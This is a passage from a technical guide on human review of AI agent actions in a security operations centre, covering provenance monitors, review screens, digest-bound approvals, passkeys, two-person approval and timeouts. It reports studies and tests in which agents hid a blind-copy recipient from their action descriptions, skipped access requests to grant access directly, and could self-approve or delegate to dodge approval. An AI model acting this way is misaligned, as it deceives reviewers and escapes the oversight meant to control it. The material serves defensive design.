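The new file inherits the sources of everything that went into it, even if the agent used only a small part. In the invoice example, report.csv therefore stays linked to the raw rows whatever it is named. The rule is cautious, so it also links a legitimate file of totals to the raw rows. The monitor therefore has to check the recorded operations to see whether the agent added the rows up or copied them.

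This rule needs adjusting for a SOC. An agent investigating an intrusion reads so much material the intruder could have influenced that almost every conclusion it reaches will depend partly on it. A warning that appears on nearly every request would soon lose its effect. It is more useful to check whether the conclusion has support from at least one source the intruder could not have written. For the supposed backup, that source could be the company's maintenance calendar or the backup system's logs, if the server cannot write to either.

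The monitor returns one of three verdicts: "violation" if the action would break the restriction, "allowed" if it would not, and "unknown" if the record is too incomplete to tell. Many systems have only two verdicts, so when evidence is missing, they must treat the action as either safe or an attack. Tsegai and colleagues' results show that treating it as safe can fail badly.

The right response to an "unknown" depends on the action. An alert should stay open. A server wipe should wait until someone has found the missing evidence or decided to proceed without it. Isolating a laptop can go ahead, with a review immediately afterwards.

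Asking the agent to check its own work is a poor substitute for an independent record. In one approach that Tsegai and colleagues tested, the agent reviewed and revised its decision, which corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 right ones into errors. In another, the agent wrote and answered its own checking questions, which corrected 25 wrong decisions but turned 132 right ones into errors. In both cases, the agent often reinterpreted the evidence it already had instead of finding more.

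Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system that separates these jobs. One agent decides what evidence to look for and another runs the searches, writing the results to a ledger that allows additions but no changes. The first agent commits to a decision, a third challenges it, and a fourth judges between them. The judge requires stronger evidence for closing an alert than for passing it to an analyst, and can order another round of searches.

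This system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, compared with 40.4% for the best of the five approaches. It passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, while the others passed between 8.5% and 14.0%. But Tsegai and colleagues designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two related detection rules for web servers. The miss rate could be much higher on other kinds of attack. An agent writes the ledger's entries, so the ledger is less independent than Hossain and colleagues' recorder, although it does stop later steps from rewriting earlier evidence.

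### Four principles for the screen

A complete record doesn't help a reviewer who has no time to read it. Hossain and colleagues propose four principles for presenting the record. The last column of the table below applies them to a server wipe at the company in the worked example. That company requires evidence from outside a server to confirm an infection before anyone wipes the server.

| Principle | In the invoice request | In a request to wipe a server |
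|---|---|---|
| Repeat the original restriction word for word | "Summary totals only" | The company's rule on wiping servers |
| Show the exact action from the recorder | The tool, the file and the recipient | The command, the server's identity and what runs on it |
| State the combined consequence in one place | The file contains raw invoice rows, and this action would send it to the auditor | This action would erase the payroll database, and the only sign of infection comes from the server itself |
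| Link every claim to its evidence, and show gaps as gaps | The two recorded steps that built the file | The log entries behind each claim, and a note that network logs are missing from 2 to 5 a.m. |

Quoting the restriction exactly means the reviewer doesn't have to remember it and the agent can't soften it. Showing the exact action protects the reviewer from a misleading paraphrase, but this helps only if the system checks the action again whenever it changes after the review.

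The third principle saves the reviewer the most work. A full log of the invoice task records that the agent selected raw rows, but that entry is several lines away from the request to send the file, among steps that don't matter, so the reviewer has to notice the connection. Hossain and colleagues' screen states the connection directly above the decision buttons.

That statement describes the effect without calling it a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction. A SOC could also display the monitor's verdict. Reviewers would then have less to work out, but they might follow that verdict as readily as Bono's analysts followed the AI agent's verdict when it wrongly cleared an email.

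### How much the display helped

To test the design, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media. Each volunteer used one of four displays to decide on 12 requests from an agent, half of them harmful. This gave 960 decisions.

The first display was an ordinary prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact action. The third added the user's restriction and a full log in time order. The fourth, the new design, contained the same facts as the third but organised them according to the four principles.

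| | Ordinary prompt | Exact action added | Restriction and full log added | Same facts, organised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved (of 120) | 66 (55.0%) | 52 (43.3%) | 39 (32.5%) | 29 (24.2%) |
| Legitimate requests refused (of 120) | 10 (8.3%) | 12 (10.0%) | 15 (12.5%) | 17 (14.2%) |
| Comprehension score | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds | 38.6 seconds | 33.2 seconds |
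| Reported workload (higher is harder) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Approvals of harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points from the first display to the last. About 22 of those points came from giving people more information, and only eight from organising it better.

The benefit of organising is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, people who used the new design approved harmful requests 7.9 percentage points less often than those who used the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more. With only 20 people per display, a few unusually careful or careless volunteers could account for the difference. The evidence that organising saves time is a little stronger. People were about 5.4 seconds faster with the new design than with the log, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds.

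A SOC that can't build the full design should start by showing the reviewer the exact action, the relevant rule and the recorded history. Organising this information is worth trying because it probably saves time and seems unlikely to do much harm, but nobody has yet shown that it improves decisions.

The new design helped least with violations that depended on several steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the new design. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files, and that a small diagram might work better. This matters in a SOC, where the reason for an action often depends on a series of lookups, such as from an outside address to an internal one, then to a device and its owner. A mistake in any lookup can lead to action against the wrong machine.

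Even with the ordinary prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of the harmful requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The volunteers had nothing to do except review, and half the requests were harmful. Professional reviewers who see a harmful request once a week probably won't reach the 76% that volunteers achieved with the new design. The new design's advantage over the ordinary prompt is more likely to carry over than the rates, though tired reviewers may ignore the extra information.

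### The cost in time and refused requests

Reviewers take about twice as long per request with the full display as with the ordinary prompt. This is practical if the company has already cut the number of requests. In the worked example, reviewing 28 requests at 33 seconds each takes about 15 minutes a day. Reviewing all 100 changes with the ordinary prompt, at 16 seconds each, would take about 27 minutes.

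These times come from volunteers who judged short, prepared scenarios. Real security requests take much longer, so the ratio between the times is more useful than the times themselves. If an ordinary review took nine minutes and a full one 18, the 28 full reviews would take the company's two reviewers a combined eight and a half hours or so, compared with 15 hours for 100 ordinary reviews. Sorting requests by risk therefore saves enough time to use the better display. Without sorting, full reviews of all 100 changes would take 30 hours a day.

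The new design also led people to refuse more legitimate requests, 14.2% compared with 8.3% for the ordinary prompt. Some of this difference may be due to chance, but the refusal rate rose at every step as people saw more information, perhaps because more detail gave them more reasons for doubt.

When harmful requests are rare, wrong refusals can far outnumber the harmful requests caught. The company's reviewers see 560 requests in 20 working days. If six are harmful and the reviewers perform as the volunteers did, they would catch two or three with the ordinary prompt and four or five with the full display. Wrong refusals would rise from about 46 to about 78, so the full display would add some 32 wrong refusals while helping reviewers catch about two more harmful actions.

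This tradeoff is good for server wipes but much less attractive for isolating laptops, where a wrong refusal can leave an infected machine connected. The company could reserve the full display for the 20 hard-to-reverse changes and show a shorter version for the sampled isolations. A third button for requesting more evidence would also help, since some reviewers refuse only because they are unsure.

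### The monitor as a block on execution

The volunteers saw only correct statements about consequences. In real use, the monitor has to produce those statements, so Hossain and colleagues tested it separately, with no people involved. They had two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, carry out office tasks that contained attacks, and compared the results with and without the monitor blocking actions it judged a violation or unknown.

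| | Harmful effects without the block | Harmful effects with it | Legitimate tasks completed without the block | Legitimate tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52 of 120 | 6 of 120 | 104 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58 of 120 | 7 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

The block prevented nearly nine-tenths of the harm, but it also prevented four legitimate tasks per model. The checks took a median of 24 milliseconds and needed no language model. When a rule is precise enough for software to apply, it makes little sense to leave the decision to a person who may be tired.

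Hossain and colleagues also gave the monitor 120 violations prepared in advance. It detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It detected 38 of the 40 local violations and 69 of the 80 cumulative ones. The number of cumulative violations it detected fell to 48 without the record of where files came from, and to 16 without any memory of earlier steps.

When Hossain and colleagues removed the user's own restriction and left the monitor to recognise generally sensitive actions, it detected only 30 of the 80, and false alarms on harmless actions rose from five to 15 out of 120. A SOC that installs such a monitor therefore has to write down its own rules about servers, accounts and evidence, since a general instruction to flag anything dangerous would work much less well.

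The monitor depends on complete records. When Hossain and colleagues removed some, it detected 51 of the 80, and agents completed only 76.7% of the legitimate tasks because the block stopped so many unknown cases. Such gaps are common in a SOC, and an intruder may create them by switching off logging. Blocking every unknown action could then paralyse the response to a real attack. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a reviewer instead, with a clear statement of what is missing.

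Sending these cases to people makes sense because people can look for evidence the monitor lacks, for example by calling the server's owner. But the reviewer is not an independent check on the monitor's other mistakes. If the monitor fails to detect that report.csv contains raw rows, the statement on the screen will omit it too, and the reviewer will see a clear request that looks harmless.

### Clearer displays and false confidence

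A display that makes reviewing easier can also make people surer of a wrong answer. After watching people struggle with the browser agent's long logs, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a clearer display. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, marked each requirement as met, unmet or unknown, and linked it to highlighted evidence. Twelve new participants then judged eight of the agent's answers, half of which were wrong, four with the old display and four with the new one.

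Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the old display and 37 of 48 with the new one, a difference too small to mean much. They spotted wrong answers in an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one did not help them catch more errors.

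Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed. They had prepared the display by hand from the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a green check mark. In an earlier test of three designs, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. People spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart, the design that focused most on the process, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The designs used different tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

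These results count against displays that repeat an agent's claims in a clearer form. They count less against Hossain and colleagues' design, which takes its facts from the recorder and shows no check marks. In their study, people's confidence matched their accuracy somewhat better with the new design than with the log. But the statements were always correct, so the study didn't test how people react when a clear statement is wrong. Hossain and colleagues say the next experiment needs to test this.

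A general warning is unlikely to solve the problem. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do everyday and professional tasks with agents secretly made deceptive. With only a notice at the start, people reported something unusual in 8.6% of cases. The rate was 20.0% with a permanent reminder beside each reply, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted people when the output looked suspicious. These rates are approximate because the paper gives conflicting group sizes, and they measure what people noticed rather than what they would have approved.

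Some warnings even increased trust. Participants who saw the reminders or alerts but missed the deception often said afterwards that they trusted the agent more. One IT professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". If every request carries a banner saying that AI can make mistakes, SOC reviewers could feel protected while they still approve harmful actions.

Interruptions helped most where people could easily check the output. Among people finding information on the web, the share who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% with the notice to 50% with the alert, but among those comparing travel options it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Each figure is based on few people, but the pattern is consistent with a larger set of experiments.

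In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right. On this view, an explanation should reduce blind acceptance only if it makes checking much easier. They tested this in five studies in which 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

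In small and medium mazes, highlighting the AI's proposed path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In large mazes, which take a long time to solve by hand, it reduced wrong acceptances because people could follow the line and see it pass through a wall. Written directions such as "left, left, up" were hard to follow and helped no more than no explanation. People also checked more carefully when a correct answer paid more.

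An agent's written summary in a SOC is more like the written directions than the highlighted path. If it calls a domain a "confirmed" control server, as one report at the university SOC did, the reviewer has to open another tool to find out why. Banstola and colleagues made such checks easier for the analysts there. Whenever the agent looks something up, separate browser software opens the same page and takes a screenshot for the report. A screenshot next to the word "confirmed" showing how few malware scanners had flagged the domain would let a reviewer judge the claim in seconds.

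Banstola and colleagues attribute much of the analysts' willingness to use the agent's reports to this ease of checking, but they did not measure how well the analysts found errors in the reports. Still, the screenshot comes from the tool, not the language model, so the agent cannot reword it.

A quick check like this mainly confirms that the agent reported its evidence faithfully. A reviewer can see when a path in the maze crosses a wall, but a forged backup note on a compromised server looks like any other note, and a screenshot would show it exactly as written. The request should therefore state where each piece of evidence came from and who could have written it. A reviewer who reads "source: a file on the server under investigation" has a reason to check the maintenance calendar before closing the alert.

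## Tying an approval to one action and to the right people

Even when a reviewer reads an accurate request and decides correctly, the executor may run a different action from the one on the screen, or run the right one twice. *Binding* prevents this by making an approval valid only for the exact action the reviewer saw. The company also needs proof that the approval came from a reviewer, because otherwise the agent or an attacker may be able to fake an approval.

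### Binding a firewall change

Suppose the company's agent finds a laptop exchanging data with a suspicious outside address, 203.0.113.40. The agent proposes blocking that address for 24 hours at the main firewall, which filters traffic between the company and the internet.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, describe a gateway that sits between an agent and the systems it acts on. For this change, the gateway would work as follows:

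1. It records the exact action with every argument: which firewall, which address, whether to block or allow, and for how long.
2. It builds the reviewer's screen from this record instead of the agent's description.
3. It computes a digest of the record, and the reviewer's approval covers that digest.
4. Before running anything, it checks that the action still matches the approved digest.
5. It marks the approval as used when it runs the action.
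6. It rejects an approval that has expired.

A *digest* is a short string that software computes from a longer text. The gateway uses a standard function called SHA-256:

digest = SHA-256(standard form of the action)

The gateway first puts the action into a standard form, because software can write one action in several ways, such as by listing the arguments in a different order. The same action then always gives the same digest, and changing a single character gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different actions with the same digest.

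Each step closes a different gap:

| Missing step | What could happen to the firewall change |
|---|---|
| Recording every argument | An approval for "a firewall change" also covers a rule that opens the payroll server to the internet |
| Showing the recorded action | The agent describes a block on a malicious address, but the recorded rule blocks the company's bank |
| Covering the digest | Someone edits the address in the record after the reviewer approves it, and the approval still looks valid |
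| Checking before execution | The agent presents a genuine approval together with a different address |
| Single use | An analyst removes the block because it was a mistake, and the agent restores it with the old approval |
| Expiry | An approval that nobody used in March takes effect in June, when the address belongs to a customer |

Kodathala and colleagues found some of these gaps in current software when they audited ten runtimes, the frameworks that developers use to build and run agents. In four of the eight runtimes whose binding they could measure, the action could change after approval. In five runtimes, an approval worked a second time after someone restored the agent to an earlier saved state. The audit covered each runtime's standard approval feature, and a careful team can close several of the gaps itself.

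In scripted tests, attackers who changed the arguments or reused an approval succeeded every time when the approval covered only the agent's session. Neither attack worked with full binding, which Kodathala and colleagues expected because the gateway runs only the stored action. Binding added only a few milliseconds per request on a laptop.

The effect of a recorded action can still change if the action refers to something by name. If the firewall rule blocks every address on a list called "malicious hosts", anyone who edits the list after the approval changes what the rule does. The gateway should replace the list's name with the addresses on it before computing the digest.

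The facts behind an approval can change too. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system that ties each approval to the current state of the task. If someone approves an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the old approval no longer authorises the payment. A SOC could cancel the firewall approval if an analyst later marks the address as harmless. Information in a SOC changes constantly, so if every change cancelled an approval, reviewers would have to approve the same actions repeatedly. It is better to tie the approval only to the few facts that the decision depended on.

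An agent can work on something else while it waits for a reviewer. In the *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) design, the system saves the complete tool call at the approval step and later resumes from that copy.

Single-use approvals need to account for retries. If the executor blocks the address but its reply gets lost, the agent will probably try again. The executor should then return the original result without repeating the action or asking for another approval. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes the same behaviour for access requests and recommends testing it before launch.

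### Keeping the check outside the agent

An attacker who hijacks an agent can use everything the agent can reach, including its files, chat window and any stored passwords. If the approval check runs inside the agent's own program, the attacker can skip it. Kodathala and colleagues therefore run the gateway on a separate machine. The agent receives a reference number for its request but never handles the approval page or the data that the reviewer signs.

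Asking for approval in the agent's chat is especially weak. Kodathala and colleagues cite a two-week study, *Agents of Chaos*, in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner and had no authority to approve it.

The agent must also have no credential that lets it act without approval. The Biometric Update article describes a test in which an assistant was supposed to file access requests. When a tester mentioned a deadline and an absent owner, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access directly, though nobody had attacked it or told it to do this.

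The article proposes giving the agent a connection that can only check access, while a separate service holds the permission to change it. That service takes the approved details from the workflow's record and ignores what the agent claims. It also checks that the approver still has authority. In the firewall example, only the executor should hold the firewall's administrator password. If the agent has it too, the agent can change the firewall without an approval record.

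An agent that needs approval to change the firewall might also avoid it by delegating the job to a second agent that doesn't need approval. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proposes that if any agent or service in a chain requires approval for an action, the whole chain should require it. The paper proves that its algorithm enforces this rule, but the proof only covers calls that go through the algorithm. An agent with its own connection to the firewall would still bypass the rule.

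Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols mathematically, to analyse their gateway. They proved its binding under three assumptions:

- The reviewer decides from the trusted part of the screen and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only a reviewer can register that reviewer's first key.
- The page shows the same action that it asks the reviewer to sign.

Removing any one of these assumptions let Tamarin find an attack. Without the second assumption, for example, the agent could register a key for an unused reviewer account and approve its own actions. The company must therefore protect key registration as carefully as the approvals. The proof applies to a simplified model of the gateway, so it doesn't rule out mistakes in the code.

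### Proving that a particular person approved

A click in a signed-in browser shows only that something used that session. The click could have come from malware or an agent controlling the browser. A one-time code is better evidence that a person took part, but an ordinary code isn't tied to a particular action, so anyone who obtains it can use it to approve something else.

A *passkey* is a cryptographic key held on a phone, a computer or a hardware security key. The website sends the device a piece of data called a challenge, and the device signs it, usually after the person enters a PIN or scans a fingerprint. The signature works only for the site where the person registered, so a fake site can't collect one that the real site would accept.

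Kodathala and colleagues include the action's digest in the challenge, so the reviewer's signature covers the firewall change. Only the reviewer's private key can produce that signature, and anyone with the public key can check it later. This also helps against a dishonest administrator, who could otherwise write "approved" into the record under someone else's name.

The signature proves that the reviewer's key was used to sign a particular digest, but not that the reviewer read or understood the action. The device doesn't show the action it is signing, so the reviewer has to trust the page. If the page shows a block on 203.0.113.40 but requests a signature for another rule, the company will have a valid signature for a rule the reviewer never saw.

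Approving actions on a separate device may help, mainly by guarding against an attacker who tampers with the display on the agent's machine. Kodathala and colleagues compared approval on a phone with a trusted prompt on that machine. The results were the same in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed only because the phone version offered an option to allow similar actions. But none of the simulated attacks tampered with the machine's display. SOC reviewers may be working during an intrusion, when an attacker could control one of the company's computers, so a separate device is still a sensible precaution for the most serious actions.

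What the device displays probably matters more than having a second device. In another simulation, the agent lied about its actions. A simulated reviewer that compared the screen with the user's task let 54% of attacks through when the agent wrote the description, and 3% when the gateway wrote it. A simulated reviewer that relied on the agent's explanation let 54% through in both cases, and the rate fell to 5% only when the researchers removed the explanation from the screen. These reviewers were programs that followed fixed rules, so the percentages do not predict how people would behave, but they show that adding an accurate description is not enough if the reviewer still relies on the agent's explanation.

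### Lessons from payments and OAuth

European payment law already requires a form of binding. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers online payments that need strong customer authentication, the regulation's term for multi-factor authentication. The payment provider must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code, and the provider may accept each code only once. If a customer approves €50 for a plumber, a thief can't use the same code to send €5,000 to someone else.

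The provider must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering. If the payer authenticates on a multi-purpose device, such as a phone, the provider must limit the damage a compromised device could do. The regulation does not require a particular technology, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the payer's device does not have to compute the code.

When a payer approves a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and the specified payees. According to a question published by the EBA, one batch might contain thousands of account numbers. A SOC faces the same difficulty when it groups 200 laptop isolations into one request. The approval should cover the full list, so that adding a laptop requires a new approval.

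Approvals for future actions need similar limits. The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built lets a reviewer approve similar future actions in advance, but only for the same recipients, accounts and file paths. In simulations where an agent tried to use such an approval for a new recipient, this option cut the attack's success rate from 20% to zero when the reviewer was fairly attentive. It raised the rate from 30% to 70% when the reviewer was careless, because one careless click also approved later actions.

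A SOC should show the reviewer more than two details of an action and bind the approval to all the details shown. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a payment-style screen that showed only the amount and payee. It let through 20% of attacks, compared with 6% for a screen that showed every argument. For a firewall change, the reviewer needs to see the address, the direction of the traffic and the duration of the change.

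OAuth, a widely used set of standards for letting one program act for a person at another service, provides a way to record such details. The program receives a token and presents it to the service. Traditionally the token carries a broad permission such as "manage firewall rules". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) defines a more exact form, which can specify, for example, a transfer of €123.50 to a named merchant's account. The server that issues tokens must refuse a request with unknown fields or missing required ones, and the service that performs the action helps enforce the details.

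Lists in these requests can grant more than people expect. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that the standard's common fields apply in every combination, so a request that lists two actions and two kinds of data covers all four pairings. If a firewall token worked this way and listed "block" and "allow" with two addresses, it would permit opening the firewall to an address that the reviewer only wanted to block. The company should use a separate entry for each change.

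The request can also pass through the user's browser, where someone could alter it, so the standard requires programs to protect the details when tampering is a concern. It lets each organisation decide how to display those details. The company would still have to make each token single-use and require the reviewer's signature.

### The Bybit theft

On or about 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in virtual assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. The theft shows how an approval step with several human reviewers can fail, although no AI agent was involved.

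Bybit kept the assets in a cold wallet, which stores cryptocurrency offline. According to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*, at least three authorised people had to sign each transaction. The signers reviewed what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the request they approved gave the attackers control of the wallet. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. CertiK's *Bybit incident technical analysis* reports that he said all the signers saw the correct address and transaction data on screen.

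That screen belonged to an outside company, Safe Wallet. Bybit's signers relied on it to know what they were approving, so attackers could deceive them without breaking into Bybit. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports the initial findings of the security firm Sygnia, which traced the attack to Safe Wallet's infrastructure and found no compromise of Bybit's. Safe Wallet confirmed the findings, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. Bybit (2025) also emphasised in a press release that its own infrastructure was sound.

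The required people signed, and their signatures covered the transaction that ran, so those safeguards worked as designed. But the signers lacked a trustworthy display of what they were signing. Binding an approval to the executed action therefore isn't enough if someone can change what the reviewer sees before signing.

The signers may have had another chance to notice. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, an expert named Fierman says the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the hardware device that held their keys. The criticism may be fair, but checking the device would have helped only if it showed the transaction in a form they could understand.

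Having more than one signer gave Bybit little protection because they all relied on the same display. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes how several employees signed through the same third-party platform. Another signer looking at the same false screen would probably have approved the transaction too.

A SOC that reviews requests in a vendor's web console depends on that vendor in the same way. For a server wipe, the company could send the recorded action straight from the gateway to a second display that the vendor doesn't control. That display should show the server's name and the action in plain words. Reviewers shouldn't have to compare digests, because Jubur and colleagues found that people are poor at comparing codes.

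### Two-person approval

*Two-person approval* means that an action runs only after two different people have allowed it, so a dishonest reviewer can't wipe a server alone. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* calls it dual authorization and presents it as a way to reduce risk from insiders. NIST suggests rotating who does the approving to make collusion harder. It also tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response.

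The executor should check that the two approvals come from different people, not just different accounts or keys. Both approvals must also cover the same digest. Otherwise, one reviewer could approve wiping a test server while the other approves wiping a payroll server, and the software might count both approvals toward wiping the payroll server.

*Separation of duties* means dividing powers among different people when it would be dangerous for one person to hold them all. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces NIST's advice that people who administer access control should not also administer audits. An administrator with both powers could add a false second reviewer, approve a wipe and then delete the evidence. The company should require two people for any change to its list of reviewers, and have someone outside that group manage the log.

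Two-person approval can also catch honest mistakes, but how many depends on whether the reviewers make the same ones. Let *a* be the share of harmful requests that the first reviewer approves, and *b* the share of those that the second reviewer also approves. Then

share of harmful requests that pass both reviewers = *a* × *b*

Suppose each reviewer working alone approves 24% of harmful requests, about the rate for Hossain and colleagues' volunteers with the organised display. If their mistakes are independent, *b* is also 24%, and about 6% of harmful requests pass both reviewers. If the second reviewer instead approves 80% of the harmful requests the first approved, about 19% pass both. Out of every 100 harmful requests, the first reviewer would then miss 24, and the second would stop only about five of those.

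The 80% is an assumption, but reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent even if the reviewers never speak to each other, because some harmful requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose each reviewer approves 4% of the easier half of harmful requests and 44% of the harder half, which still averages 24%. Two reviewers deciding separately would then both approve 0.16% of the easier half and 19.4% of the harder half, or nearly 10% overall.

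The two reviewers will probably agree even more often if the second can see the first one's decision. An existing approval may anchor the second reviewer as the AI's estimate anchored the pathologists, and each reviewer may assume that the other has checked the evidence. The software should therefore hide the first decision until the second reviewer has decided.

Both reviewers can make the same mistake, however careful they are, if they rely on the same false description. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models from nine vendors as automated reviewers. In one request, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent added a hidden copy to an outside address but left this out of its description. All 15 models approved the request when they saw the agent's description but refused it when they saw the actual email.

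Choosing models from different vendors didn't help because the description never mentioned the hidden copy. Across all 23 harmful requests, the models caught 30% when given the agent's descriptions and 98% when given the true actions. With the true actions, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, but that would have been about 2% without the refusals caused by placeholder text in the test messages. A model could therefore be a useful extra reviewer if it is given the true action, but adding more models doesn't make up for leaving that out.

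Human reviewers can also be more independent if they use different sources. Before a server is wiped, a security analyst could examine the signs of infection while the server's owner checks what runs on it and whether a backup exists. The owner might notice that the wrong server has been selected, which the analyst would miss. But if each checks only their own part, nobody checks the analyst's judgement about the infection. The owner should at least see where the evidence of infection came from and be able to ask for more.

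Requiring two approvals also makes wrong refusals more common. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 14% of legitimate requests, as the volunteers did with the organised display, and their mistakes are independent, about 26% of legitimate requests will fail to get both approvals. If their mistakes overlap, fewer legitimate requests will fail, but the second reviewer will also add less protection.

In the worked example, two-person approval for all 20 hard-to-reverse changes would take 40 reviews a day. The eight sampled isolations would bring the total to 48, just under the 50 that the two reviewers can do properly. A small flood would overload them, and if one reviewer were off sick, nobody could approve a server wipe.

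If the company first made half of those 20 changes easier to reverse and required two-person approval only for the other 10, the total, including the sample, would fall to 29 reviews a day. If that still took too much time, the company could limit two-person approval to actions that permanently destroy data and changes to the approval system.

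## Handling escalation, pressure and emergencies

An attacker who can't defeat the ordinary approval step may look for situations where a company relaxes it. Every company needs some exceptions, because reviewers go home, managers have urgent work, employees lose their phones and approval software breaks down. But an attacker can create or imitate most of these situations, for example by starting an intrusion at night, inventing a deadline or posing as an employee with a lost phone. The company should therefore write the rule for each exception in advance, when nobody is pressing for an answer.

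### When the reviewer is absent

If the reviewer for a serious request is away, the request can wait or the software can pass it to a deputy. Waiting keeps the decision with a person who knows the systems involved, and it suits a server wipe, which is rarely urgent. Passing the request on is quicker, but the deputy may know less about the server. Appointing more deputies shortens the wait further but gives an attacker more accounts to steal.

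The company should name deputy reviewers beforehand and give them the same screen and evidence as the regular reviewers. The workflow software should choose who receives an escalated request, because a hijacked agent could otherwise pick the most lenient person.

Reviewers should also feel free to escalate a request when they are unsure. If the two reviewers in the worked example escalated one in ten of their 28 daily requests, a senior analyst would receive about three a day. At 19 minutes each, these would take just under an hour.

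Attackers can easily use public holidays to predict when few people will be on duty. Intruders got into the British retailer Marks and Spencer's (M&S) systems on 17 April 2025, the Thursday before Easter. M&S noticed late on the Saturday afternoon, and its crisis team first met at 10 p.m. These times come from the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the transcript of a UK parliamentary hearing with M&S executives. The executives did not suggest that the attackers chose the holiday deliberately.

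One sign of abuse is a series of serious requests that arrive just after a shift change or keep reaching the same deputy. Another is a refused request that reappears when a different person is on duty.

### When nobody answers in time

A *timeout* is the point at which the software stops waiting for a reviewer. If the software then refuses the request by default, an attacker can stop an infected machine from being isolated by keeping the reviewers busy until the request lapses. If it proceeds by default, an attacker can get a harmful action, such as a server wipe, to run when nobody reads the request.

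Delay matters because intruders move quickly. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from first access to another system, a period it calls "breakout time". The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike says intruders were 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of entry, according to Salivio (2026), in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*.

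CrowdStrike sells products that detect intrusions, so it benefits when customers worry about speed. Its average is also a poor guide to the typical case, since a few very slow intrusions could raise it considerably. But even if the true average were twice as long, a request left overnight would be answered far too late.

Suppose an intruder takes over the finance director's laptop. The detector raises an alert after five minutes, and the agent needs another five to investigate and propose isolation. Because isolating this laptop could disrupt more than one person's work, the company's rules require a reviewer. The request waits 11 minutes in the queue, and the review takes 19, so the approval delay is 30 minutes. The time from entry to isolation is

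detection + investigation + the shorter of the approval delay and the timeout

With no timeout, isolation comes after 40 minutes, 11 minutes later than the average breakout. If the software isolates the laptop after waiting ten minutes for an answer, that falls to 20 minutes, nine minutes before the average breakout. Neither arrangement would stop the 27-second breakout, which would be over before the detector raised its alert. Only an automatic rule close to the detector could help against intruders that fast.

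A shorter timeout also doesn't speed up detection. M&S took two days to notice its intruders, so getting approval ten minutes sooner would hardly have mattered.

| When nobody answers | If the intrusion is real | If the request is harmful | Sign of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The intruder keeps their access | No damage | Isolation requests lapse while other alerts occupy the reviewers |
| Proceed with the full action | The action runs in time | The action runs and may do permanent damage | Serious requests arrive when few people are on duty |
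| Contain briefly, then ask again | The intruder loses the laptop for a few hours | An innocent employee loses the laptop for a few hours | The same machine goes offline repeatedly without anyone deciding |

Refusing is the right default for any action that destroys something, grants access or weakens a defence. Wiping a server, creating an administrator account and closing an alert should all wait until somebody has read the request. For an action meant to contain a threat, the company can use the intermediate option in the last row.

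### Containment that expires

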